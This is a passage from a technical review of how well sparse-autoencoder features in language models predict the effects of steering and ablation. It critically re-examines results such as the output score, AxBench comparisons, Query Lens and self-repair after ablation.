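The features that ranked high for both the probe and the gradient flipped 12.1% of answers, but it is unclear whether activation explains this. Tiwari and colleagues write that this shared set keeps only features that are active and aligned with the probe, but neither of their rankings included activation. The shared features may still have fired more often than the others. Measuring their activations, and ranking the same dictionary by a_i (d_i · g) on the same statements, would test whether activation accounts for the flips.

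## Steering with features chosen by their measured output effect

Feature A in the worked example was a poor choice to ablate but the best one to steer with. So if readout weights are a good guide to any kind of edit, we might expect that kind to be steering.

In 2025, Arad and colleagues amplified features in Gemma 2 and checked whether the tokens with the largest readout weights became more likely. For about 60% of the features they sampled, none of the top twenty tokens reached a 1% probability.

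### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues give each feature two scores. Both start from the feature's label, meaning the twenty tokens with the largest readout weights.

The input score measures how well the label describes what the feature detects. It uses the token with the highest activation in each of 20 to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature. The score is the share of these tokens that appear in the label.

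For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times a_max, the activation of the most active feature:

a_i′ = a_i + 10 a_max

They then found the label token that the steered model ranked highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, its support is

P = (1 − r / |V|) p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without amplification. Label tokens rarely follow "In my experience," so P without amplification is usually close to zero. If we drop that term, each feature needs only one forward pass.

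The rank has almost no effect on the output score, which is effectively the probability of the most likely label token after the push. A token with a probability of at least 0.01 can't rank below 100th, and Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996 for such a token.

Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, or roughly 27 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 features, far longer than computing the readout weights.

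The output score does not measure fluency, and a strength of ten is more than good steering usually needs. For three features that steered well, the best strengths were 1.6, 4 and 6. A high score shows that a feature can make the model produce one of the feature's tokens, but the text could still be unreadable. As Arad and colleagues define it, the intervention also replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error may cause some of the change in output.

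### "Primary" and "hair"

One feature in layer 8 is labeled with forms of the word "primary". Its input score is 0.822, so it fires mainly on that word, but its output score is only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it while the model continued the prompt "She saw a", low and medium strengths had no visible effect. At high strength, the model just repeated "school".

Amplifying this feature is like inserting the word "primary" into the text, after which the later layers predict what usually follows. The label names the word the feature detects, and the feature affects the output through indirect paths. It probably has this label because Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to embed tokens at the input and to score them at the output. An early-layer feature that still resembles the embedding of "primary" will therefore have a large readout weight for that word.

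A feature in layer 22 is labeled with forms of "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. At the best steering strength, the model continued the same opening with a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. In this case, the label predicted the effect.

### Depth and the overlap between the scores

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Researchers have also found changes with depth by examining only the weights.

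Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar change across the layers of Gemma-2-2B in *From Input to Output*. In early layers, the tokens with the largest readout weights often resembled those that activate the feature, while in deep layers they came closer to describing the actual effect of steering. In the middle layers, neither the activating text nor the readout reliably described that effect.

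Few features have both a high input score and a high output score, and even then the output score can be misleading. The label of one layer 18 feature begins with forms of "contact" and includes "lenses" further down. The feature has an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215, but amplifying it makes the model write "lenses" repeatedly. It acts much like the feature for "primary", but its output score is fairly high because its label includes a word that often follows "contact".

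Arad and colleagues checked whether this was typical by measuring how often each generated token appears next to the feature's top label token in ordinary text. The association was much stronger for features with input scores of at least 0.1, whatever their output scores. They suggest that features with high input and output scores may be less useful for steering than their output scores imply.

The scores compare lists of tokens, so they could miss a match in meaning. Liu, Li and colleagues compared meanings instead, using an AI agent to describe what activates a feature and what the feature promotes when amplified. Among the 215 Gemma-2-2B features for which both descriptions passed their tests, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%.

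Most of these pairs were related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. About 7% of the 215 had no evident connection. One of these features responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The exact shares are uncertain, because two researchers who independently classified 40 features agreed on the type of relation for only 70% of them.

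### Filtering features by output score

Arad and colleagues tested whether selecting features by output score improves steering, using their count of label tokens in short generated texts. Without a filter, the texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 label tokens. Removing the 60% of features with output scores below 0.01 raised the average by about 0.4, and keeping only features with scores above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random sets of features of the same sizes gave no significant improvement.

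Some of this gain comes from discarding early layers, since features from later layers already averaged about 0.8 without a filter. Within the later layers, the strictest filter still raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4.

The test is partly circular, because the score and the outcome both depend on the same twenty tokens. It does show that one forward pass on one prompt helps predict what happens in longer texts on other prompts. But it doesn't compare the output score with a ranking by readout weight. Every feature has twenty top tokens, however small its weights for them, and none of the comparison sets consisted of the features with the largest weights.

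### The AxBench results

AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a less circular test. It pairs each SAE feature with a written description of a concept, and a language model judges whether steering with the feature brings that concept into the text. The judge gives the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

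Wu and colleagues found SAE features relatively poor at steering. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-9B-it, with 1,000 pairs of a concept and a feature from layer 20 or 31. They used five instructions per concept to choose the steering strength and five others to measure the result.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
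| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold. This compares their scores under the strictest filter with AxBench's published scores, and the ratios are 2.9 at layer 20 and 3.4 at layer 31. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, so most of the gain at layer 31 was present before filtering.

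They suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while AxBench uses GPT-4o-mini.

The order of averaging may have contributed too. Arad and colleagues average each rating over the five test instructions and then take the harmonic mean. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) follow AxBench's procedure and take the harmonic mean for each text before averaging.

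Suppose two texts are fully fluent, but one has the concept and ignores the instruction, while the other follows the instruction and lacks the concept. Scoring each text and then averaging the scores gives 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging the ratings first never gives a lower score, so if AxBench's published figures use the other order, some of the gap is an artifact of that difference.

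The filter also changes which concepts the average includes, because it removes some pairs. Arad and colleagues don't report how many pairs survive, but we can calculate an upper limit. Scores can't be negative, so if a share f of the pairs survives with an average score of 0.546, the average over all pairs is at least 0.546 × f. The unfiltered average at layer 20 was 0.293, so f is at most 54% at that layer. The same calculation gives at most 82% for layer 31. Both limits assume that the filtered and unfiltered averages come from the same generated texts.

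The true shares could be much lower. At layer 20, the steering score fell from 0.373 to 0.338 as the output-score threshold rose from 0.001 to 0.01, then jumped to 0.546. The features with output scores between 0.001 and 0.01 must therefore have steered better, on average, than those above 0.01. This uneven pattern could mean that few features were left at the higher thresholds, or that the output score is a noisy predictor of steering within this layer.

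The filtered SAE features had an advantage in this comparison because the other methods in the table had to attempt every concept. The filter doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept if it rejects the only feature for that concept. With this advantage, the filtered features beat ReFT-r1, a method trained on labelled examples, at layer 31 but not at layer 20. Arad and colleagues report that the filtered features reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20, but that is the ratio to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA, and the ratio to its score is 87%. Prompting the model scored about twice as high as the filtered features at both layers.

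### A null result on a smaller model

In September 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues tested the output-score filter on 500 AxBench concepts with features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and did not find the gain. They compared filters by the area under a curve of average steering score against the share of pairs kept, which deals with the problem of missing concepts. The area for a filter based on their agent's descriptions was 30.5% larger than for the output-score filter and 23.2% larger than for no filter, so the output-score filter's area was about 6% smaller than that for no filter.

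They found that high output scores were less reliably associated with fluent, relevant text in this model. In their runs, average steering scores fell once the strength went above 2, and at 3 or more the texts were mostly repetition. The output score is measured at a steering strength of 10, where the model may already be producing only repeated tokens, so features that ruin the text could easily get high scores.

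Liu, Li and colleagues think their null result is consistent with the earlier gain on the 9B model, because the model, judge, instructions and rule for choosing strengths all differed. Changing only the rule for choosing strengths lowered the average score on the same generated texts from 0.140 with AxBench's rule to 0.105 with Arad and colleagues' rule.

The paper's own filter takes far more compute. The agent uses about 760,000 language-model tokens to describe each feature, and a language model then predicts from the descriptions whether the feature will steer well.

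### Selection by change in confidence

The output score uses readout weights to select the tokens it checks. In a study first released in October 2025, Wang and colleagues instead measured how amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence, regardless of which tokens become more likely.

They began by asking whether SAEs with more interpretable features steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six sparsity levels, on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe what activates a feature and then use that description to predict which new passages would activate it. They measured steering by running the AxBench procedure on 100 features per SAE.

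Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we ignore ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE in a pair steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the densest. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better.

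The steering score also depends on what activates each feature, because the judge looks for a concept taken from a description of what activates it. A feature that responds to tourism and promotes the names of islands could therefore get a low concept rating even if its effect is strong and coherent. If most features promote something other than what activates them, as Liu, Li and colleagues found, the score could understate how well many of them steer.

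Wang and colleagues then selected features by a measure they call Delta Token Confidence. They define the confidence of a next-token distribution as

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j, summed over the k most likely tokens

and subtract its value in an unmodified run from its value with the feature amplified. Despite the name, a lower C_k means a more confident model. They used k = 1, a strength of ten and the opening "From my experience,", so the measure is the change in −log p for the top token. If the top token has a probability of 0.2 before the edit and 0.8 after it, the change is log 0.2 − log 0.8, or about −1.39.

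The top token can differ between the two runs. An edit that replaces "the" with "hair" as the top token at the same probability scores zero, even though it changes the model's prediction, but an edit that makes the model uncertain about everything scores highly. Wang and colleagues consider the features with the largest changes in either direction.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
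|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Delta Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report that their measure improves steering by 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table give gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The 52.52 appears to be the difference in percentage points between two average improvements over unfiltered steering, 127.63% for their measure and 75.11% for the output score. Their measure did worse than the output score in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. For one design in Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.143, compared with 0.389 for the output score.

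How they chose the features probably inflates the gains further. For each SAE, they formed several sets from the extremes of the ranking, some with as few as one feature, ran the steering test on each and kept the best. The best of many small sets will often score well by luck. The sets chosen by output score were the same size, but the comparison is fair only if they also tried the same number of those sets.

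This may also explain why the output score helped on Gemma-2-2B here but not in the test by Liu, Li and colleagues, though the two studies also used different SAEs and layers. Neither study tested the output-score filter on a model newer than Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, both released in 2024.

After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 2025 preprint had compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, and found a correlation of −0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability can't predict which SAEs steer best once researchers choose good features. But a steering score based on a few features is noisier than one based on 100, and that noise alone would weaken the correlation.

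### Total change in the output

*Look Before You Steer* also screens features without using their readout labels. It clamps each feature at a reference value, adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all tokens, and discards features whose total is below 0.01. Unlike Delta Token Confidence, this total is large when one token replaces another at the same probability. But a large total can also come from a change the experimenter doesn't want.

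Features that pass the screen can still be hard to steer with. In the paper's 9B model, 2.7% of features at layer 20 needed a stronger push than the largest tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. The output scores of Arad and colleagues show nearly the opposite pattern, since they are low in the middle layers and high near the end. The two measures can differ because a feature in the middle of the network may easily change the output through later layers without promoting the tokens in its label.

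## Where readout weights do predict what a feature does

Readout weights should predict a feature's effect best when few later layers can change the feature's output, and when the effect is measured on the logit of the token with the largest readout weight. Liu and Deng measured that logit and got the strongest result in favour of readout weights. They removed features whose top tokens formed a coherent group and paired each with a control feature. Across 16 tests on two models, removing the feature moved the logit of its top token more than removing the control did in 88 to 100% of pairs.

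### Features with coherent top tokens

Liu and Deng picked out these features from weights alone, without running the model on any text. A feature's ten highest-weighted tokens had to be spelled alike, as "http", "HTTP" and "https" are, and their embedding vectors had to point in similar directions. Its weights also had to concentrate on a few tokens. To measure concentration, they converted the top 100 weights s_j into probabilities and took the entropy:

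p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k),  H = −Σ p_j log p_j

H is low when one or two tokens stand far above the rest.

They set each cut-off at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and used the same cut-offs for every other layer. On average, 26% of the features in each layer of Gemma-2-9B met all three criteria, compared with 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. One such feature, in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens. A language model given only each feature's top five tokens matched the classification about 91% of the time, though the sample excluded features that met only some of the criteria.

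For the ablations, Liu and Deng drew 100 coherent features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B (layers 5 to 40) and eight in Llama-3.1-8B (layers 16 to 30). For each feature, they took the passage that activates it most, cut the passage off at the token where the feature peaks, and set the feature to zero. They measured how much this changed the next-token logit of the feature's top token.

Each control came from the same layer as its matched feature, fired at the same position, failed all three criteria and had a decoder vector within 5% of the feature's in length. Liu and Deng found controls for 51 to 99 features per layer, 1,289 pairs in all.

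The median change in a layer was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits for the coherent features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls. The median for coherent features rose fairly steadily with depth in Llama, from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30. In Gemma it was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40.

### How the design favours the readout

These numbers are close to the best case for readout weights. Each feature is about as active as it ever gets, so zeroing it is about the largest edit an ablation can make. On most text, the same feature is weaker or off.

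The edits to the control features were probably smaller. Zeroing a feature removes a vector of length a_i ‖d_i‖, and Liu and Deng matched the controls only on ‖d_i‖, the length of the decoder vector. They zeroed the coherent feature at its peak activation, while the control only had to be firing. If the coherent feature's activation is 50 and the control's is 5, the first edit is ten times as large. The median effects differed by factors of 11 to 228, so a difference in activation could explain much of the gap in some layers but is unlikely to explain all of it in others.

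The outcome measure also favours the coherent feature, because both members of a pair are judged by that feature's top token. A control with a strong effect on some other token would still score lower. But Liu and Deng also measured the change in the whole next-token distribution, and it was much larger for the coherent features, which suggests that the choice of token isn't the only reason they scored higher.

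The comparison uses the absolute change, so a feature would also count as a success if removing it made its top token more likely. A large change in one logit also may not affect the answer, because the token may have had little chance of being chosen anyway.

The experiment also doesn't test the rule of picking the features with the largest readout weights. The three criteria concern how the top tokens relate to each other and how far a few of them stand out. Liu and Deng didn't check whether coherent features with larger weights had larger effects.

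### Why coherent labels appear at different depths

In Gemma 2, the share of features with coherent top tokens is high in the first layers, falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the end. In Llama 3.1, it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer. These patterns hardly changed when Liu and Deng made the cut-offs stricter or looser.

They attribute the difference to how the two models represent tokens at the input and the output. Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, so it uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. An early feature's readout label can therefore just be the token the feature detects, as with the "primary" feature.

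Llama 3.1 uses separate vectors for reading and scoring tokens, so the same kind of early feature gets no coherent readout label. Liu and Deng found these features by comparing the SAE's encoder vectors, which determine when each feature fires, with the input embeddings. By this measure, the share of coherent features in Llama was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. The same measure in Gemma gave nearly the same U-shape as the readout, partly because its features' encoder and decoder vectors are so similar.

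Zeroing coherent features at layer 5 in Gemma moved their top tokens by 1.4 logits, which could happen even if the early labels name what a feature detects. Each prompt ended at the token where the feature peaked, which for a feature of this kind is probably the labelled token itself. Removing the feature would erase part of the model's representation of that token, which could affect how likely the model is to repeat it.

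A change this size is compatible with the near-zero output scores that Arad and colleagues found in early layers, because those scores depend on probability. Raising a token's logit by 1.4 multiplies its probability by at most about four, so a token with a probability of one in a million stays below one in 200,000.

### Features for a single token

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects, on ordinary text, of features that fire on one word and its variants. They studied six models and three families of SAE. They used weights to select the features to ablate, comparing each feature's decoder vector with the input embedding of every token. A feature qualified if its best match had a cosine similarity above 0.2 and stood out from the second best more clearly than in 99% of the layer's features.

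They ran each model on 4,096 web passages, zeroed each feature wherever it fired, and averaged the change in its token's logit. As controls, they used features with similar activation that were not single-token features. They counted only a fall in the logit as a success.

The fall was significantly larger than for the controls in 178 of 208 layers, after correction for the number of tests. Of the 30 layers without a significant result, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B. All 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B had a significant result.

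But the typical effect was tiny. The 208 layers came from seven combinations of model and SAE, and the median fall was between 0.002 and 0.03 logits in all of them except Llama-3.1-8B, where it was 0.37. Effects also depended on the kind of word, with 58% of the features for numbers moving their token's logit by more than 0.1, compared with 13% of those for content nouns.

The median changes in Liu and Deng's experiment were mostly tens or hundreds of times larger. The two studies selected features differently, but much of the gap probably comes from testing a feature at its peak instead of wherever it fires.

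In Gemma, the effect of ablation on the token's own logit grew with depth. For one set of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the logit fell by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Ablations in early layers disturbed the predictions read off later layers much more, which fits the idea that early features act mainly through the layers that follow.

The pattern was reversed in Llama-3.1-8B, where the average fall was largest at layer 1, at 1.83, and only 0.11 at layer 30. Llama uses different vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a decoder vector that matches a token's input embedding need not have a large readout weight for that token. Much of this early effect probably passes through later layers that copy or repeat the word, in which case the readout formula would not have predicted it.

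Cho and colleagues also tested whether matching a token's vector was enough to produce the effect. In a model with tied embeddings, this match is close to a readout weight with the vectors' lengths divided out, so the test bears directly on the readout rule. In five layers of Gemma-2-2B, they ablated other features that matched a token's vector equally well but didn't qualify as single-token features. The median effect was almost zero (+0.00004), compared with −0.0032 for the single-token features.

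Across 2,950 ablations of the closest available controls, the strength of the match had almost no correlation with the change in the logit (−0.024). Few of these controls matched their token as closely as the single-token features did, which may have hidden a relationship among stronger matches. Still, a large readout weight seems to be more informative when it is far larger than the feature's weights for other tokens.

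Two features with the same label can also differ greatly in effect. For the token "al", as in "et al.", ablating a feature at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B lowered the logit by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with another. Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role must be rechecked whenever the SAE changes.

### Descriptions based on output

People also use readout weights to write better descriptions of features. Automatic descriptions usually come from a language model that reads the passages that activate a feature most, so they reveal little about how the feature affects the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave the describing model other evidence. One of their methods, VocabProj, supplies the tokens with the largest readout weights. Another, TokenChange, supplies the tokens whose logits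 change most when the experimenter clamps the feature to a chosen value.

They found that descriptions based on output captured a feature's effect better than descriptions based on activating text. For VocabProj, they compared the four ways of pairing the SAE's encoder or decoder with the embedding or unembedding matrix, and chose the decoder with the unembedding based on how well the resulting descriptions matched what activates a feature. So readout tokens carry some information about a feature's inputs too.

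This is good evidence that readout labels provide information about a feature's effects that activating passages don't. But the evidence concerns the wording of descriptions, and an accurately described feature can still be too weak to change an answer.

### Adding the later layers to the readout

If readout weights go wrong because they leave out the later layers, we could try to put those layers back. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, do this with the same product of matrices that gave the full gradient earlier. For a feature with n layers after it, the score of token t is

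u_t · (I + J_n) … (I + J_2)(I + J_1) d_i

Without the matrices J_k, the score is the ordinary readout weight. The difference between two answers' scores is the gradient score for their margin, leaving out the activation and ignoring the final scaling.

The matrices J_k depend on the text the model is processing, so Lee and colleagues have to run the model on a reference input to compute them. Query Lens is therefore less simple than the readout, and its labels could change with the choice of input.

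To test the labels, they steered with each feature at several strengths on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and found the 25 tokens that rose most in rank. A method's score is the share of those tokens that it had also placed in its top 25. They sampled 100 features from every layer of GPT-2 Small and from four layers of each of the other models.

| Source of the predicted tokens | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
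|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout weights | 12.6% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Tuned lens | 12.0% | 5.4% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Logit change when zeroed | 5.7% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Logit change when clamped to 10 | 12.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Query Lens | 15.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens did best in all four models, improving on readout weights by 13 to 73%, but the absolute gains are small. In Qwen3-1.7B, it correctly identified an average of 2.3 of the 25 tokens, compared with 2.1 for readout weights.

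Although the percentages here are low, the readout's score was about 250 times what chance would give. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a random list of 25 would score about 0.05%. Readout weights also predicted the effects of steering better than ablation did, which is further evidence that the effect of removing a feature can be a poor guide to the effect of amplifying it.

Both methods scored lower on features further from the output, but the relative advantage of Query Lens grew. We would expect this if indirect paths are the problem. If they were the whole problem, though, Query Lens should have come much closer to 100%. Query Lens is a linear estimate around one input, while the test uses large pushes on other prompts.

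The labels from Query Lens also looked more coherent. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, readout weights produced a mixture of word fragments and unrelated words, while Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation", "WWF" and "zoo". When a language model rated the token lists for coherence from 0 to 10, those from Query Lens averaged 0.7 to 1.9 points higher, depending on which model the features came from. Greater coherence makes the labels easier to read but isn't evidence that they are correct.

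The tuned lens, an older correction, fits a linear map for each layer that carries the residual stream towards its final state, then applies the unembedding matrix. It did no better than plain readout weights in any of the four models. Lee and colleagues suggest that the map fails because researchers fit it to whole residual streams, which contain many features at once and look quite different from a single decoder vector. Another problem, raised by He and colleagues, is that the text used to fit a lens can influence which tokens it predicts.

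All of these methods give each feature one list of tokens, but many features may not have one fixed effect. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. Few features changed the logits along a single consistent direction. Features tied to static information, such as facts, more often had structured effects, though these usually spanned several directions. The effects of features tied to context-dependent operations were mostly diffuse.

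### When the positive and negative findings are compatible

A feature's direct effect on a token predicts the effect of ablating the feature well if later layers add little to that direct effect, the feature is active where the model gives its answer, and the experiment measures that token's logit. Experiments that support using readout weights as predictors meet more of these conditions than experiments that count against it.

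Liu and Deng chose prompts that activated the features, and Cho and colleagues averaged only over positions where a feature fired. The ranking by probe weight in the truth experiment did not ensure that features were active.

The choice of which outcome to measure probably explains more of the disagreement. The null result for the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" in Gemma 3 27B came from counting judged replies, so the logit of "Yes" may still have fallen.

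Query Lens and the Gemma results both suggest that readout weights best predict a feature's effect near the output, but removing single-token features had its largest effect at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B. The number of steps between the feature and the outcome may matter more than the layer's position. Liu and Deng also tested an outcome only one layer away, using weights to find features that should change where the next layer's attention heads attend. In 93 to 100% of pairs, removing these features changed the relevant head's attention more than removing controls did, even as early as layer 5.

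Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee a different answer, because the fall in the token's logit has to exceed its lead over the rival. The fall can be large enough, as when Oskin changed many predictions by removing the few components that promoted them most directly. Whether a single SAE feature can change the answer depends heavily on how active it is. At layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, the median change had a size of 7.1 logits when features were at their peak. A fall that large would overturn most leads if the rival's logit stayed the same. On ordinary text, the single-token features at layer 39 lowered their token's logit by an average of 0.6, which is enough to overturn only a narrow lead.

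## What an ablation without effect can and cannot show

A feature can help produce an answer even if removing it changes nothing, because another part of the model may then do the same job. If that happens often, it could explain the null results from ablating the features with the largest readout weights, even if the model normally relies on them heavily.

### How a model absorbs an ablation

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured how a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family responds to ablating one layer. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced each layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts and measured how much the logit of the model's top token fell. They compared this fall with the layer's direct contribution to the logit.

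An ablation also removes anything later layers would have computed from the output, so the logit was expected to fall by at least the output's direct contribution. In most layers and on most prompts, it fell by less. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 promote the same token more strongly. The late MLP layers, which often lower the top token's logit, lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was removed. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

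Suppose a feature writes 1.0 towards the answer, but removing it lowers the margin by only 0.3. A backup that was idle while the feature was active may now supply the other 0.7, in which case the feature did provide 1.0 of the margin in the original run. Alternatively, a later layer may subtract 0.7 in response to the feature's write. The feature then contributed only 0.3 in the original run, and removing it also removes the subtraction. In this second case, the ablation measures the feature's contribution correctly, and direct logit attribution overstates it.

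Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

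Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that up to 30% of self-repair comes from the final normalisation. When an ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, the normalisation scales up the remaining logits, but this rescaling can't change which of two answers the model prefers.

The more recent *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the parts that seem to step in after an ablation were already opposing the removed part in the intact model, and that the ablation only releases them. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that during ordinary runs of five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer often wrote in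 the removed output's direction instead. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern, so this opposition can't explain the backups that researchers have found in GPT-2.

If opposition is the more common mechanism, the defence of readout weights is much weaker, because the small effect of the ablation is then accurate. But these experiments removed layers, heads and neurons, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show the Hydra effect. Features with large readout weights may be especially subject to it, since late MLP layers often suppress the leading token, which these features directly promote.

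### Testing for a backup

We can look for redundancy by removing parts both separately and together. If two parts back each other up, removing both should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports such a case in GPT-2 small. The task uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other, averages 2.57. Attention heads known as name movers copy the right name to the output. Ablating the three main ones lowers the margin by only 0.28. Ablating those three together with their backups, eleven heads in all, lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). For the same number of random heads, the joint effect is close to the sum.

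Other searches for backups have found little. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that carry the distinction between living and non-living things in four models, then searched again for others that could do the same work and found almost none. The second search could have missed a backup spread over a very large number of connections, but the result is a reason not to assume redundancy whenever an ablation has no effect.

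Ablating a single unit can also have little effect because it removes too little of the feature. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating one unit in a language model with an unusual design changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information). According to the paper, training spreads each feature over many units, so it recommends removing the shared direction from all of them at once. Feature splitting in SAEs creates a similar problem, since removing one of several similar features may leave most of the concept in place.

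Redundancy could explain why removing the sixteen features has no effect even if they contribute to the answer, but it does less to justify the rule that picked them. Someone who wants to change an answer by removing sixteen features needs sixteen whose removal changes it, so these are a poor choice for that purpose even if backups elsewhere in the model explain the lack of effect.

### Fifteen name features in GPT-2

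Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ablated SAE features on the same task with names, using sentences that drew on sixteen names. Munigety trained a small SAE of 1,024 features on the residual stream at layer 9, at the last token of the prompt. For each name, Munigety found at least one feature that fires much more when that name is the right answer than when it is the wrong one.

Ablating one of the top ten features lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 logits when its own name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Ablating many at once did surprisingly little:

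| Features ablated | Average margin | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer without being necessary, and that the model has redundant pathways for the task. The first conclusion follows from the numbers, but the second doesn't. The top ten features belong to ten different names. If the test prompts use all sixteen names equally often, ablating the ten features removes the relevant one on ten of every sixteen prompts, and the expected average fall is 10/16 × 0.67, or about 0.42 logits. The measured fall was 0.39. The single-feature effects therefore account for the joint result almost exactly, without redundant pathways.

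The experiment ablated up to fifteen features, but probably only one or two of them were relevant to any given answer. To test for redundancy, we would have to ablate several features that all support the same name and see whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of their individual effects.

The effect looks even smaller in accuracy, because a 0.67 drop in the margin rarely flips an answer when the average margin is 3.71. Accuracy fell to 98.4% with the first feature and stayed there, which would be one wrong answer if the test had 64 prompts.

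Selecting the features by activation may also have contributed. Among the ten features, those that distinguished the two roles most sharply tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56, though from only ten points). The feature for "Sid" fired 321 times as strongly when Sid was the right answer, and ablating it caused a loss of 0.34 logits. For "Jane", the ratio was 19 and the loss was 1.16 logits.

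### Nine features behind an in-context task

A July 2026 experiment by Hoang and colleagues had the opposite outcome. One task gives Gemma-2-2B a made-up code in which pairs of ordinary words stand for labels. The prompt then hides one pair among irrelevant words, and the model has to produce its label. The researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

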